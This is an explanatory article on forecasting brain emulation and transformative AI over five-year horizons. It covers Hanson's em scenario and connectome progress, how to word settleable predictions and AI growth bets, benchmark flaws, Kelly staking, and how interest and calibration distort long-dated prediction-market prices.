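# Five-year forecasts and bets on brain emulation and transformative AI

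## What is being forecast, and why five years

Forecasts about artificial intelligence and brain emulation (copying a particular human brain into software) range from next year's products to societies a century away. Some forecasters write down a claim with a date and a probability, and a few bet money on it, so that anyone can check within about five years who was right. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, published a list of such predictions in February 2018. When he graded the list in 2023, he remarked that predicting five years out had felt fifty times harder than predicting one year out, not five.

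Alexander's figure of fifty is an impression, since difficulty has no unit, and the reason he gave is more useful than the number. Few new trends can appear within a year, so one-year forecasts are mostly guesses about how current stories will end. Five years is long enough for developments that hardly anyone was following at the start to emerge. GPT-2, which Alexander counts as the first decent language model, did not yet exist when he wrote his list. The longer horizon also led him to drop his usual clear criteria and probabilities for part of the list and simply guess. Five years later, he found it hard to judge how good those vaguer guesses had been.

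### Dated forecasts and scenarios

A dated forecast has the form "by 1 January 2028, X". In 2023, for instance, Alexander gave a 15% chance that by that day some big economic indicator, such as GDP or unemployment, would show a visible bump or dip as a direct effect of AI. People can dispute what counts as "visible", but the claim will be either true or false on that date. A dated forecast can also be that something won't happen before a given date. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2023) reviewed predictions he had made five years earlier about self-driving cars, AI, robotics and space, with dates running up to 1 January 2050. He wrote some of them as "by" a certain year and others as "no earlier than" a certain year. Under his rules, a "no earlier than 2019" prediction is correct if 2018 ends without the event.

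A scenario forecast describes a future period through many connected claims that depend on the same assumptions. The economist Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) is a book-length example about a society of emulated people, including their wages, cities, law and love affairs. In his *Book Review* on his earlier blog, Slate Star Codex, Alexander pointed out that the successful forecasts Hanson cites as precedents were mostly simple numerical estimates, such as population figures, and rarely pictures of a society. No single source can settle whether a picture of a society was right, as a census can for a population figure.

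If a scenario makes ten independent claims, each with an 80% chance of coming true, the chance that all ten come true is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. Even a good scenario will therefore probably get some details wrong, and a single miss is weak evidence against it. In real scenarios, the claims are not independent. If a shared assumption fails, dozens of details may be wrong too, and a reader who counts each miss separately will count the same error dozens of times.

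### Why five years

Alexander chose five years because his blog turned five in February 2018. He also thought his yearly predictions were reaching the limit of their usefulness, since not much changes from one year to the next and most of what does change is hard to capture in an objective prediction. In the same post, carried by the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2018), he said he would grade the new list on 15 February 2023.

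Setting a date to check a forecast is useful only if the forecaster is still around then, still cares about the subject and still means roughly the same thing by the words. These conditions usually hold after five years but often fail after thirty. Brooks's category "not in my lifetime" is an extreme case. If the event happens while he is alive, he can mark himself as too pessimistic, but if he is right, he will not live to confirm it.

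Shorter forecasts also let a person learn from the results more often. A forty-year career has room for eight consecutive five-year rounds of forecasting, but at most one or two rounds long enough for forecasts about the middle of the century. One-year rounds give even more practice, but mostly in guessing how current events will turn out. Five years is a compromise, and the argument would still hold for four or seven.

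### How an emulation would work

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) gave the idea its standard form, which is to scan the structure of a particular brain in detail and then build a software model so faithful that, on suitable hardware, it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. In the Scientific American interview *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson compared this to running old software on a new computer. A programmer can write an emulator that makes the new machine look like the old one without understanding how the old software works.

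The scan destroys the brain. In the usual procedure, described in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into slices often just tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice under an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its errors. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. According to a Gizmodo article based on a conversation with Hanson, researchers would also need a mathematical model of each kind of brain cell that maps incoming signals to outgoing signals and to changes inside the cell. The emulation, or "em", consists of these models connected according to the map and run on a fast enough computer.

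Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish emulation from simulation mathematically. Let x(t) be the state of the brain at time t and I its input. A rule f determines the brain's next state, x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and its output is O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with its own rule F, simulates the brain if it starts from a matching state and, given the same inputs, produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain only if F and f are the same rule, apart from a relabelling of the states. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model would most likely invent one, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

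Sandberg and Bostrom hypothesise that a database of low-level facts about the brain, plus the local rules by which each part changes from moment to moment, would be enough to emulate it, even if nobody knew why a given piece of cortex is organised as it is. If so, emulation is a very large engineering job rather than a scientific mystery. The size of the job depends on which details a faithful model needs. Zanichelli and colleagues list glial cells, hormones and the slow chemical signals that adjust whole circuits among those it may or may not need.

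Mapping has advanced the furthest. In *A connectomics milestone* (September 2026), Januszewski and Jain announced a complete map of the male fruit fly's central nervous system, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, the largest so far by number of neurons. A human brain has 86 billion neurons, about half a million times as many. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of reconstructing one neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome to roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, reconstructing a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace than those of larval zebrafish.

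Even a perfect map of a brain's connections is not enough to emulate it. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, explains that the fly's connectome gives the number of contacts between two neurons but not how strong each contact is, how long a signal takes to cross it or what electrical properties each cell has. Modellers guess these values, borrow them from other work or fit them to data. In a 2024 model that Mineault describes, every neuron had identical settings, and one constant, found by trial and error, scaled all the connections. The model still showed simple behaviours, which is impressive, but it captured little of the individual fly. To fill the gap, researchers would like recordings of activity in a living brain, but these lag behind the maps. Zanichelli and colleagues found that, as of 2025, no laboratory had recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once with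 single-neuron resolution. The best efforts reached about half the nervous system of a worm and about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain.

### The premise of "The Age of Em"

Hanson assumes that emulations have become cheap, which he expects within perhaps a century. He also supposes that they will arrive first, when other kinds of AI are less than halfway to human-level ability. His evidence is informal. He asked experienced AI researchers how far their fields had come in twenty years, and they told him 5 to 10% of the distance to human level. At that pace, the whole distance takes two to four centuries. Alexander objected that larger surveys of researchers gave less than fifty years for human-level AI, and that Hanson had not asked any neuroscientists the equivalent question about emulation.

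If Hanson's premise holds, an employer can train one em for a job and copy it a million times. Because labour is so easy to copy, wages fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of renting the hardware, and ems displace humans in most jobs. The world economy, which now doubles about every fifteen years, may double every few weeks. Hanson thinks the era might last only a year or two of calendar time, though it would seem far longer to ems running at a thousand times human speed.

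Hanson does not claim that all this will happen. He applies standard theories from physics and economics to the assumed technology. When he has to choose a detail, he picks either the most likely value or a simple one that makes analysis easier. In a passage that Alexander quotes, Hanson expects his analysis to usefully inform at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and at least 10% whether or not they hold. The first figure is a conditional forecast, a probability for one thing given that another has happened. If both figures were exact rather than minimums, and the analysis were useless whenever the assumptions failed, the figures would imply a one-in-three chance that the assumptions hold.

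### AGI, transformative AI and "AI 2027"

Most current forecasts concern the other route, in which engineers build capable AI without copying anyone's brain. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most of the intellectual work humans do. Definitions vary widely, and Alexander, in his 2023 predictions, called the term meaningless. He wrote that some systems might or might not meet some people's criteria by 2028, and that if one did, hardly anyone would notice beyond an article in some technology publication. Transformative AI is defined by its effects, as AI that changes the economy or society about as much as the industrial revolution did. An em of a competent accountant would be a sort of AGI, and an economy that doubled every few weeks would easily count as transformed, so the two routes differ more in how the machine is made than in what it could do.

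In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) tell the story of this second route month by month and predict that superhuman AI will have a greater impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution had. They complain that claims about the future are often frustratingly vague, so they tried to be as concrete and quantitative as possible.

### The words for keeping score

According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the company Eon Systems says it has connected an emulated fly brain to a virtual body, and it plans to emulate a mouse brain of 70 million neurons within two years. A forecast's horizon is the time from when it is made to the date by which it can be checked, which is two years for the mouse emulation. A probability forecast gives a numerical chance that the claim will come true, such as a 10% chance that Eon will emulate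 the mouse brain on time.

A forecast's settlement criterion is the written rule for declaring it true or false. Eon's plan has none that outsiders could apply. Zanichelli and colleagues count a model as "whole brain" if it includes at least 90% of the animal's neurons (63 million for this mouse), and they require an accurate, complete connectome before calling any model an emulation. A looser rule might accept any model that makes a virtual mouse walk. The choice of rule already matters for the fly. Eon claims a complete emulation, while Mineault writes that "we have not uploaded flies". Two people who had bet on a fly emulation without agreeing on a rule would now disagree about who won.

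Odds are the ratio of the two stakes in a bet. If a doubter bets against the mouse at 4:1, she risks 4 dollars to win the believer's 1. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the claims come true, so it can only be measured over many claims. Someone who gives 70% to each of a hundred claims is well calibrated if about seventy come true, and overconfident if only forty do.

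### From five years to a century

No result due by 2031 will settle whether an em economy doubles every few weeks. A five-year record might still bear indirectly on that claim, which reaches decades ahead, by showing whether the forecaster or the method deserves trust. But this assumes that skill at five-year forecasts carries over to fifty-year ones, which is doubtful.

The other connection is through the intermediate steps. Sandberg and Bostrom borrow the computer scientist Nick Szabo's idea of a "falsifiable design", which requires anyone proposing a technology that does not exist yet to list its untested assumptions and the experiments that would reduce the uncertainty. At least one part of Hanson's premise can be treated this way, the order in which emulation and other AI arrive, because people can track the progress of both from year to year. His chapters on wages and clans are much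 further from any test. For example, a working mouse emulation in 2028 would make ems more believable but would not show what they would earn.

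## Writing a prediction that can be settled

As with the fly emulation, nobody could say who had won a bet that brain emulation is coming along fast. To make a prediction that can be settled, the forecaster has to choose what to measure, where the figure will come from, what value counts and by what date. She also has to say what happens if the result falls close to that value, and who decides if the two sides still disagree.

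### From a hunch to a claim

A forecast should name something measurable, such as the share of a mouse's neurons that appear in a published connectome, rather than "progress in emulation". The threshold could be the 90% that Zanichelli and colleagues use, and the deadline could be 31 December 2031. The forecaster might accept only a peer-reviewed paper as evidence, since outsiders can rarely check a company's press release. She should also decide in advance how to settle the forecast if the paper reports 88% with an error margin of three points, or if a journal has accepted it but not published it by the deadline. A named judge can settle any cases she didn't foresee.

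In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used language models to do this drafting on a large scale. The models wrote 14,073 rough questions, whose general meaning was clear but which were too vague to settle objectively, and then added precise criteria. Other models removed duplicates and questions that seemed trivial, ambiguous or impossible to settle by searching the web, leaving 1,499.

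An expert then settled 100 of the remaining questions by hand and found three that should be annulled, or declared void, because the data were missing. A US government shutdown had halted data collection for one, and the permitted sources did not publish the figure for the other two. On Metaculus, a forecasting site where people write the questions, about 8% have been annulled. The questions in this experiment all fell due within about three months, whereas the source for a five-year claim has far longer to disappear.

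Even a precise criterion takes some judgment to apply. Bosse and colleagues gave the 1,499 questions to three copies of one model, two of which had identical instructions. Those two disagreed on 70 questions.

### The clairvoyance test

Before anyone commits to a prediction, decision analysts can test its wording by imagining a clairvoyant who knows every event and measurement, past and future, but has no judgement of her own. The wording passes if she could say whether the claim came true without asking what its author meant. The mouse claim nearly passes, but she might ask whether a map pieced together from two animals counts, so the forecaster should write "one mouse".

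Alexander's list of predictions for 2028, on Astral Codex Ten (2023), includes a 50% chance that some product like "AI with stable memory" fulfils the promise of that model and is useful enough for release. A clairvoyant who knew every product and sales figure still could not settle this prediction, because Alexander did not say what the promise was. Peter McCluskey responded to the list with his own numbers in Bayesian Investor's *5 Year Predictions* (2023), and thought the phrase too vague to bet on.

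McCluskey could sometimes estimate how much a prediction's vague wording mattered. Alexander gave a 15% chance that AI would have a visible, direct effect on a big economic indicator. McCluskey gave 12% if only GDP, unemployment and inflation count and "direct" has a strict meaning. He gave 20% if interest rate futures also count and it is enough that he thinks they probably reflect an expected rise in rates because of AI. His view of the economy is the same in both cases, so the eight-point difference comes entirely from the wording.

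A long description can still be imprecise. Alexander gave a 25% chance that an AI would play arbitrary computer games as well as a mediocre human. He specified that it could practise against itself and that programmers could spend a few days adapting it to each game, but he didn't say who would pick the game or run the trial. McCluskey put the chances at 35% true, 25% false and 40% "too hard to resolve". For a stricter version, in which the AI has to learn a new game about as fast as a person does, he raised the chance of "too hard to resolve" to 45%.

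This is a good habit, because a forecaster who allows only "true" and "false" has to include his doubts about the wording in his probability, where nobody else can see them. Readers can also use McCluskey's three numbers to calculate what he would expect from a bet that both sides agree to cancel if nobody can settle it. Among the cases that do get settled, his chance of "true" is 35 out of 60, or 58%, more than twice Alexander's figure.

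A prediction can pass the test and still be hard to settle, because no real judge is clairvoyant. Alexander gave a 33% chance that at least 350,000 people in the US would talk every week to an AI they consider a kind of romantic companion. Only a clairvoyant could come close to counting them. He said he would accept a company's figures or, failing that, his own sense of whether he was hearing about such relationships as often as that number would suggest.

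Alexander gave a 5% chance to another forecast, about people who regularly talk to an AI "advertised as a therapist or coach". McCluskey expected millions to use AI that way, but he gave the forecast only 6% because he thought companies would be cautious about how they advertised. The word "advertised" makes the claim easier to check, but the claim can then fail even if huge numbers of people use AI as a therapist or coach, which is presumably what Alexander cared about.

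### A growth bet, clause by clause

In August 2026 five people agreed on terms for a bet about whether AI will soon cause explosive economic growth. The philosopher William MacAskill staked $10,000 on fast growth, and the AI researcher Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $25,000 each. The economist Benjamin Moll staked $40,000 against it, and Andrew Ho staked $200,000. The totals are $240,000 against $60,000, or odds of 4:1, which correspond to a 20% chance of fast growth. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), which reported the bet, describes both sides as sincere and favors Moll's side.

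The terms, set out in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), come down to one inequality. Let y(q) be US real GDP per capita in quarter q. The fast-growth side wins if, for some quarter Q no later than the last quarter of 2033,

y(Q) ≥ 1.15 × the highest y(q) in any quarter up to and including Q − 4.

In words, GDP per capita must be at least 15% above its peak as of a year earlier. According to *Real gross domestic product per capita*, a page in the St. Louis Federal Reserve's FRED database, the figure rose 2.6%, from $65,799 in the last quarter of 2022 to $67,513 a year later. At that pace, a 15% rise would take about five and a half years.

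The bettors named one official series, real GDP per capita from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), down to its table and code. This keeps the losers from switching to a more favorable measure, such as total GDP, which can grow because the population grows, or GDP in current dollars, which can grow because prices rise. Because the threshold is a percentage increase (15%), it doesn't matter if BEA later expresses the series in another year's dollars. Despite the bet's title, growth counts whether or not AI caused it, so the judge avoids the argument about "direct effects" that left McCluskey with two numbers.

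Measuring growth from the previous peak keeps a recovery from a recession from counting as a boom, which could happen if GDP were compared only with the same quarter a year earlier. If GDP falls by just over 13% and then recovers fully within a year, it has grown by 15% from the bottom but is only back at its earlier level. Something similar happened during the pandemic. By the growth rates in BEA's *Selected NIPA Tables* (2021), total US GDP in the second quarter of 2021 was about 12% higher than a year earlier, but only about 2% higher than in the first quarter of 2020. An older bet between Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders, quoted in Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*, also uses a peak. Barnett wins if either gross world product or world energy consumption exceeds 130% of its previous yearly peak before 2043.

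The bettors agreed to count only human beings when calculating GDP per capita. If official statistics ever counted AI systems as part of the population, measured growth per capita could disappear even as output grew explosively. MacAskill posted this clause, which protects his side, just as Moll posted the clause about recession rebounds to protect his own. Emulations would be harder to classify than other AI, since people might disagree about whether a copied human mind is a human being. Under this clause, GDP per capita could also rise because the number of people falls.

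**Close calls and revisions.** BEA normally publishes three estimates of each quarter's GDP over about three months. In *GDP Per Capita* (2026), Advisor Perspectives put growth per capita in the first quarter of 2026 at 1.44% after the second estimate, then raised it to 1.91% after the third. These are annual rates, so the revision changed the level of GDP per capita by only a little over 0.1%. Under the terms, if a release shows growth between 14.5% and 15.5%, the bettors rely on the third estimate for that quarter. Half a point on either side of the threshold could absorb several revisions of that size, although revisions might well be larger in an economy growing at 15%.

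If a figure falls outside the band, the bettors don't wait for revisions. If a release shows 15.6%, the fast-growth side wins at once and keeps the win even if BEA later revises the figure to 14%. The other side can win only once BEA publishes its first estimate for the last quarter of 2033, probably in early 2034. Without such a rule, the loser could keep hoping for a revision, since official statistics are never quite final.

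The third estimate may not appear. In December 2025, after a government shutdown, BEA (2025) announced that it would publish two estimates of third-quarter GDP instead of three and called the second the equivalent of a third estimate. BEA's *Gross Domestic Product, 3rd Quarter 2025 (Updated Estimate)* then revised growth up by only 0.1 percentage points. If a bet had depended on that quarter, BEA's statement would probably have persuaded most people to accept the updated estimate as the third, but the loser could have insisted that there was no third estimate.

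**The arbiter.** A neutral third party will decide any such dispute, and what happens if BEA abandons the series. The bettors put off choosing this person, which makes this the loosest clause. Once a dispute begins, each side will know which ruling it needs and can judge candidates by how likely they are to give it. The bettors could have named someone in 2026, but that person might be unavailable or no longer neutral by 2034.

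**Payment.** The $300,000 is split into three separate bets (MacAskill against Moll, Albanie against Ho, and Cohen against Ho), so nobody has to cover anyone else's losses. The amounts are in August 2026 dollars and rise with the consumer price index. Otherwise, at 3% inflation, $40,000 paid in early 2034 would buy only what about $32,000 bought at the start. If MacAskill wins, Moll will pay the money to a charity of MacAskill's choice that works on AI safety or related risks. No third party holds the stakes in escrow, so the bettors keep the use of their money for seven years and rely on one another's honour and reputation for payment.

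### Precision and relevance

This care makes it likely that the five will agree on who won, but they may still disagree about what the result means. For example, if GDP per capita grew by 12% every year until the end of 2033, it would more than double. That is far faster than ordinary growth, but MacAskill's side would still lose.

Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a standard scoring method, can give a clear result that is even further from what people want to know. They are attractive for bets because anyone can check the score, and Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu have bet on some. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in 2024, consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model receives a description of the problem and the existing code, and it passes if its changes to the code pass a set of hidden tests.

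OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these problems, chosen because the company's o3 model had not solved them consistently. Engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one, the tests looked for a function under a name that the task description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. Another error favoured the models, because every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix, or details of the problem text, for at least some tasks, presumably from having seen them in training.

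The flawed problems found in the audit make up about 16% of the benchmark. If no model could solve them without inside knowledge, the highest score a model could reach without it would be about 84%, and the outcome of a bet on a score of 90% would largely depend on how many answers had leaked. OpenAI concluded that higher scores no longer reflected meaningful improvement in real software development. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

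OpenAI then audited SWE-bench Pro as well. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, pass rates on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some tests were too strict, while others checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. Someone who had bet in early 2026 that a model would reach 80% on SWE-bench Pro within five years would have won easily, but the score would not have shown exactly what the model had learned to do.

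Even on a sound benchmark, a model's score can vary with the hardware and computing resources used to run the test, so the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* documents both. A criterion based on a benchmark should therefore specify who runs the test, what equipment they use, and what happens if the benchmark's makers correct or withdraw it.

"AGI exists by 2031" has the opposite fault. It is close to what many people want to know, but a clairvoyant who had watched every AI system perform every task would still have to ask which definition of AGI to use. A forecaster can write one down, but with each clause added to make it easier to check, critics have another reason to say that a system that meets the definition isn't really AGI.

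One way to keep a prediction relevant is to let a person settle it instead of a statistic. The economist Bryan Caplan and Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the risks of AI, have a bet on whether things will get "extremely crazy" by the end of 2044. Under the terms in Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if in some year real world output has plausibly been at least four times its 2024 level, or at most half of it. Otherwise he pays $1,000. Output is meant "conceptually, as opposed to officially", and Caplan himself decides what is plausible. This protects the bet against statistics that fail to keep up with a strange new economy, but it would work poorly between people who didn't trust each other.

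The writer Freddie deBoer offered Alexander a three-year wager based on a bundle of statistics. A prediction-market page, *Will the US economy still be normal*, reproduces conditions from the wager. DeBoer predicted that all 17 of them would hold in February 2029, including that US GDP would be within −30% to +35% of its February 2026 level after inflation. Together, the conditions describe a normal economy better than any one of them could, but one unusual statistic would be enough for deBoer to lose. Small risks add up, as they do with the claims in a scenario. Even if each condition had a 95% chance of holding, 17 independent conditions would all hold only 42% of the time.

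The problem is worse for forecasts about human extinction and other outcomes far in the future. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) gives slow feedback and "elusive proxies for long-run outcomes" as reasons why ordinary forecasting tournaments are a poor fit. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) tested a way to look for better proxies by having experts map out which questions would be most informative about AI risk. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance to an AI catastrophe this century, and would move to 21% if AI beat a certain benchmark by 2030 and to 19% if it didn't. She would learn almost nothing about the risk from the answer, however cleanly the question can be settled. A question that is harder to settle but could move her to 40% or 10% would be worth far more effort to word carefully.

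## Turning a probability into odds and stakes

Once two people have agreed on the wording of a claim, they still have to agree on odds. Suppose the believer risks $1 to win b dollars, and she thinks the event has probability p. Her expected gain is pb − (1 − p), which is zero when

p = 1/(1 + b).

This is the break-even probability. At 4:1, b is 4, so she breaks even at 1/5, or 20%. The doubter risks 4 to win 1, so he breaks even if the event has an 80% chance of not happening, which is the same as a 20% chance of happening. Prediction markets, where people trade contracts on future events, use prices instead of odds. A "yes" contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who buys one for 20 cents risks 20 cents to win 80, the same 4:1 odds.

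### What an accepted bet reveals

*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* describes 20% as the "implied probability" of fast growth, but perhaps none of the five bettors believes it. Suppose a believer thinks the chance is 40% and a doubter thinks it is 5%. At 4:1 odds, the believer expects to gain 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 = $1 for each dollar staked, and the doubter expects to gain 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 4 = 75 cents for every $4 staked. Both would accept any odds between 1.5:1 and 19:1, so the odds they agree on depend on how they bargain.

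An outsider can therefore infer only that she thinks the chance is at least 20% and he thinks it is at most 20%. If she also turns down an even bet, she presumably thinks the chance is below 50%. Offering her a range of odds would reveal more about her probability than the one bet she accepted.

A market with many bettors on both sides is more informative, because anyone who thinks the price is wrong can trade until it moves. How the price relates to traders' beliefs depends on how they choose their stakes. Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, describes two results. One, from Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz, is that if traders value each doubling of their wealth equally, the price is the average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth. If the 40% believer and the 5% doubter are equally rich, the price will be 22.5%. If the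 doubter is four times as rich as the believer, it will be 12%.

Charles Manski showed that a market's price can differ widely from its traders' average belief if they care only about their expected gain. Suppose they all have equal budgets and stake everything. At a price of 20 cents, "yes" buyers put up 20 cents of every dollar in the market, so they make up a fifth of the traders. Each "yes" buyer may put the probability anywhere from 20% to 100%, and each "no" buyer anywhere from 0% to 20%. The average belief could therefore be as low as 4% or as high as 36%.

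One bettor put up most of the money against fast growth, so the growth bet is more like a bet between two people than a market.

### How much to stake

Expected gain is a poor guide to how much to bet. The 40% believer expects to gain $1 for every dollar she stakes at 4:1, so by that standard she should stake everything she has, even though she thinks she will probably lose it. The Kelly formula, which John Kelly of Bell Labs published in 1956, instead maximises the long-run growth rate of her money. If she stakes a fraction f of her bankroll (the money she has set aside for betting), a win multiplies it by 1 + bf and a loss by 1 − f. She chooses f to maximise

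p ln(1 + bf) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f),

and setting the derivative to zero gives

f = p − (1 − p)/b.

For p = 0.4 and b = 4, this is 0.4 − 0.15 = 0.25, or a quarter of her bankroll. Over a long run of such bets, staking a quarter would grow her bankroll by about 11% per bet. Staking half would grow it by only about 2%, and staking 60% would shrink it.

The formula is sensitive to overconfidence. If the true probability is 25%, she should stake only about 6% of her bankroll. Staking a quarter of it would lose money in the long run, even though the odds are still in her favour. Nobody's probability for a claim about AI in 2031 is very reliable, so it makes sense to stake less than the formula gives.

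Inferring a bettor's belief from their stake is hard because the stake also depends on their bankroll. At 4:1, the formula recommends a $10,000 stake both for someone with $40,000 who thinks the probability is 40% and for someone with $800,000 who thinks it is 21%.

Small stakes are also a weak test of sincerity. Someone who publicly claims 40% but privately believes 10% expects to lose only $50 on a $100 bet at 4:1, and the publicity could easily be worth that much to a blogger or company founder. On a $10,000 bet, they expect to lose $5,000, a much higher price for publicity. But two people have to agree on a settlement criterion even for a $100 bet, and that agreement may well be worth more than the money.

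### Five years of locked-up money

Maresca gives the example of a trader who can buy a contract for 50 cents and thinks it is worth 60. The trader expects to make 10 cents whether the market settles tomorrow or in five years. But in five years, the same money might have grown by 50% or more in a diversified portfolio.

At 5% interest, a guaranteed dollar in five years is worth 1/1.05⁵ today, or about 78 cents. Someone who is sure that an event won't happen will therefore pay no more than 78 cents for a "no" contract. Since a "yes" and a "no" together always pay $1, the matching "yes" price is 22 cents. If "yes" fell to 10 cents, "no" would cost 90 cents and earn only about 2% a year, less than the 5% the sceptic could earn in the bank. A few enthusiasts can therefore keep "yes" near 22 cents even when hardly anyone expects the event.

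The same calculation works for less extreme beliefs. Let D be today's value of a dollar paid at settlement, here 0.78. A trader who thinks the event has probability p will buy "yes" only if it costs less than Dp, and "no" only if "yes" costs more than 1 − D(1 − p). If p is 20%, she buys "yes" below 16 cents and "no" when "yes" is above 37 cents. Between those prices she doesn't trade. This gap is 22 cents wide whatever she believes, but most of it lies above her belief if the event is unlikely and below it if the event is likely. Prices therefore tend to stay too close to 50%.

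A trader can sell before the five years are up, but this improves her return only if other traders have already come round to her view. If nothing else changes, a "no" contract that she buys for 78 cents gains about 5% a year as the settlement date approaches, which is what the bank would have paid her.

### Paying people to wait

The simplest remedy is to pay interest on open bets. Kalshi, a prediction market regulated in the US, announced in October 2024 that it would pay 4.05% on cash and open positions. Its help page now lists a variable rate of 3.50% for US customers with an average balance of at least $250. If the trader could get 5% elsewhere, she gives up about 1.5% a year by betting on Kalshi. The highest price at which "yes" can get stuck then falls from 22 cents to about 7.

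This is a big improvement, but the rate can change at any time, so nobody can lock it in for five years. Some traders also have better alternatives than a savings account. *Long-Run Prediction Markets Just Got More Accurate* puts the average return on a broad range of shares at about 7% a year. If traders could earn that instead, "yes" could get stuck at up to about 15 cents, although the comparison is rough because shares are risky. Kalshi also pays interest on a position's current value, so the interest halves if the price does.

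Polymarket pays 4% a year on positions in selected markets "to keep long-term pricing accurate", according to its documentation. As of March 2026, it listed 13 eligible events, all about elections, national leaders or a ceasefire in Ukraine, so traders in a long-dated AI market would not have earned the 4%.

Two private bettors could put their stakes in an index fund and let the winner take everything. If they would have owned the fund anyway, they give up no return while they wait. But in a bet on AI, the value of the fund may depend on who wins. Suppose shares would be worth three times as much after an AI boom as without one. At 4:1, the believer risks one share at the lower price to win four at the higher price. In dollars, she breaks even at a probability of 1/13, or about 8%, instead of the 20% she would need if the share price were the same either way.

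Manifold uses play money called mana. According to Manifold's *Community FAQ*, each new account starts with 1,000 mana, and users can't sell mana for cash. Mana tied up in a five-year market still can't be used for other bets, so Manifold lends users more. In January 2026 it introduced margin loans of up to 100% of a user's net worth, with a cap of 5% of net worth for any one market, according to Manifold's *New financial system* (2026).

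These loans cost 0.03% a day, or about 11% a year, so they are of little use for a bet held for five years. A user who borrowed 78 mana to buy a "no" that was certain to win would owe at least 120 by the time she collected her 100. *Problems with Manifold's Loan System* argues for paying interest instead. A loan covers only part of the cost of a bet, whereas interest can keep a bet fair even for someone who values future profits less than present ones. But Manifold would have to create a lot of new mana to pay the interest.

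Metaculus forecasters enter probabilities without staking money and receive points, partly for how they do compared with others on the same question. The lowest forecast allowed on a yes-or-no question is 0.1%, according to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*. Because forecasters don't have to lock up money to give a probability that low, a Metaculus forecast for an unlikely event five years away avoids the distortion that can keep a market price near 22%.

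Points give people less reason than money does to work hard on their answers, and a badly designed points system can reward the wrong thing. *Mantic Monday* pointed out that someone who spent a second picking a random number on each of a thousand questions would lose a lot of money on PredictIt, a real-money market. Metaculus's points system at the time encouraged people to forecast even when they had nothing to add. Metaculus replaced that system in November 2023 and now averages each forecaster's score over the question's lifetime.

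Some Metaculus contests also offer cash. The *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* has a $10,000 prize pool for forecasts entered by 17 January. But a prize for one year's forecasts does little to encourage careful work on questions about 2031.

### Do long-dated prices match outcomes?

The largest recent test comes from Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, who compared prices with outcomes for 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket, up to the end of 2025. Le sorted the trades by subject, size and time left until settlement. For each group, he fitted the equation

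ln(actual odds) = a + b × ln(odds implied by the price),

where both odds are for the event happening. If a is zero, a slope b of 1 means that the prices are well calibrated, and a slope above 1 means that they are too close to 50%.

On Kalshi, the average slope rose from 0.99 in the last hour before settlement to 1.32 for trades made more than a month ahead. If a is zero, a slope of 1.32 means that events priced at 20 cents happen about 14% of the time. For political contracts more than a month ahead, the slope was 1.73, so events priced at 20 cents would happen about 8% of the time. Entertainment contracts were nearly well calibrated at the same horizon, with a slope of 0.96. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) also found that the calibration of sports contracts depends strongly on the time left before settlement.

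Lost interest can't fully explain why prices are too close to 50%. Political contracts on Kalshi had a slope of 1.83 between two days and a week before settlement, when the interest on a dollar is less than a tenth of a cent. Le suggests that committed partisans on both sides may keep political prices near 50%. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan reproduced this kind of bias on Kalshi by assuming modest disagreement among traders and a slight tendency to overstate small probabilities. A long-dated price corrected only for interest may therefore still be too close to 50%.

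Even this much data is of little use for judging a five-year bet on AI. Le's longest category is "more than a month". His Kalshi trades begin in July 2021, four and a half years before his cutoff, so no five-year contract could have run its full term. None of his six subject categories is AI. The number of trades also makes the results look more precise than they are, because all the trades in one contract share the same outcome. When Le allowed for this, the standard errors grew about fiftyfold, and roughly half of the variation in slopes between groups turned out to be noise.

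An older study by Lionel Page and Robert Clemen, which Maresca summarises, covered 1,787 markets on the site Intrade. More than 100 days before expiry, prices of 20 and 80 cents were off by 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points. But traders usually also know less about distant events, so it is hard to tell from real markets how much of the error comes from locked-up money.

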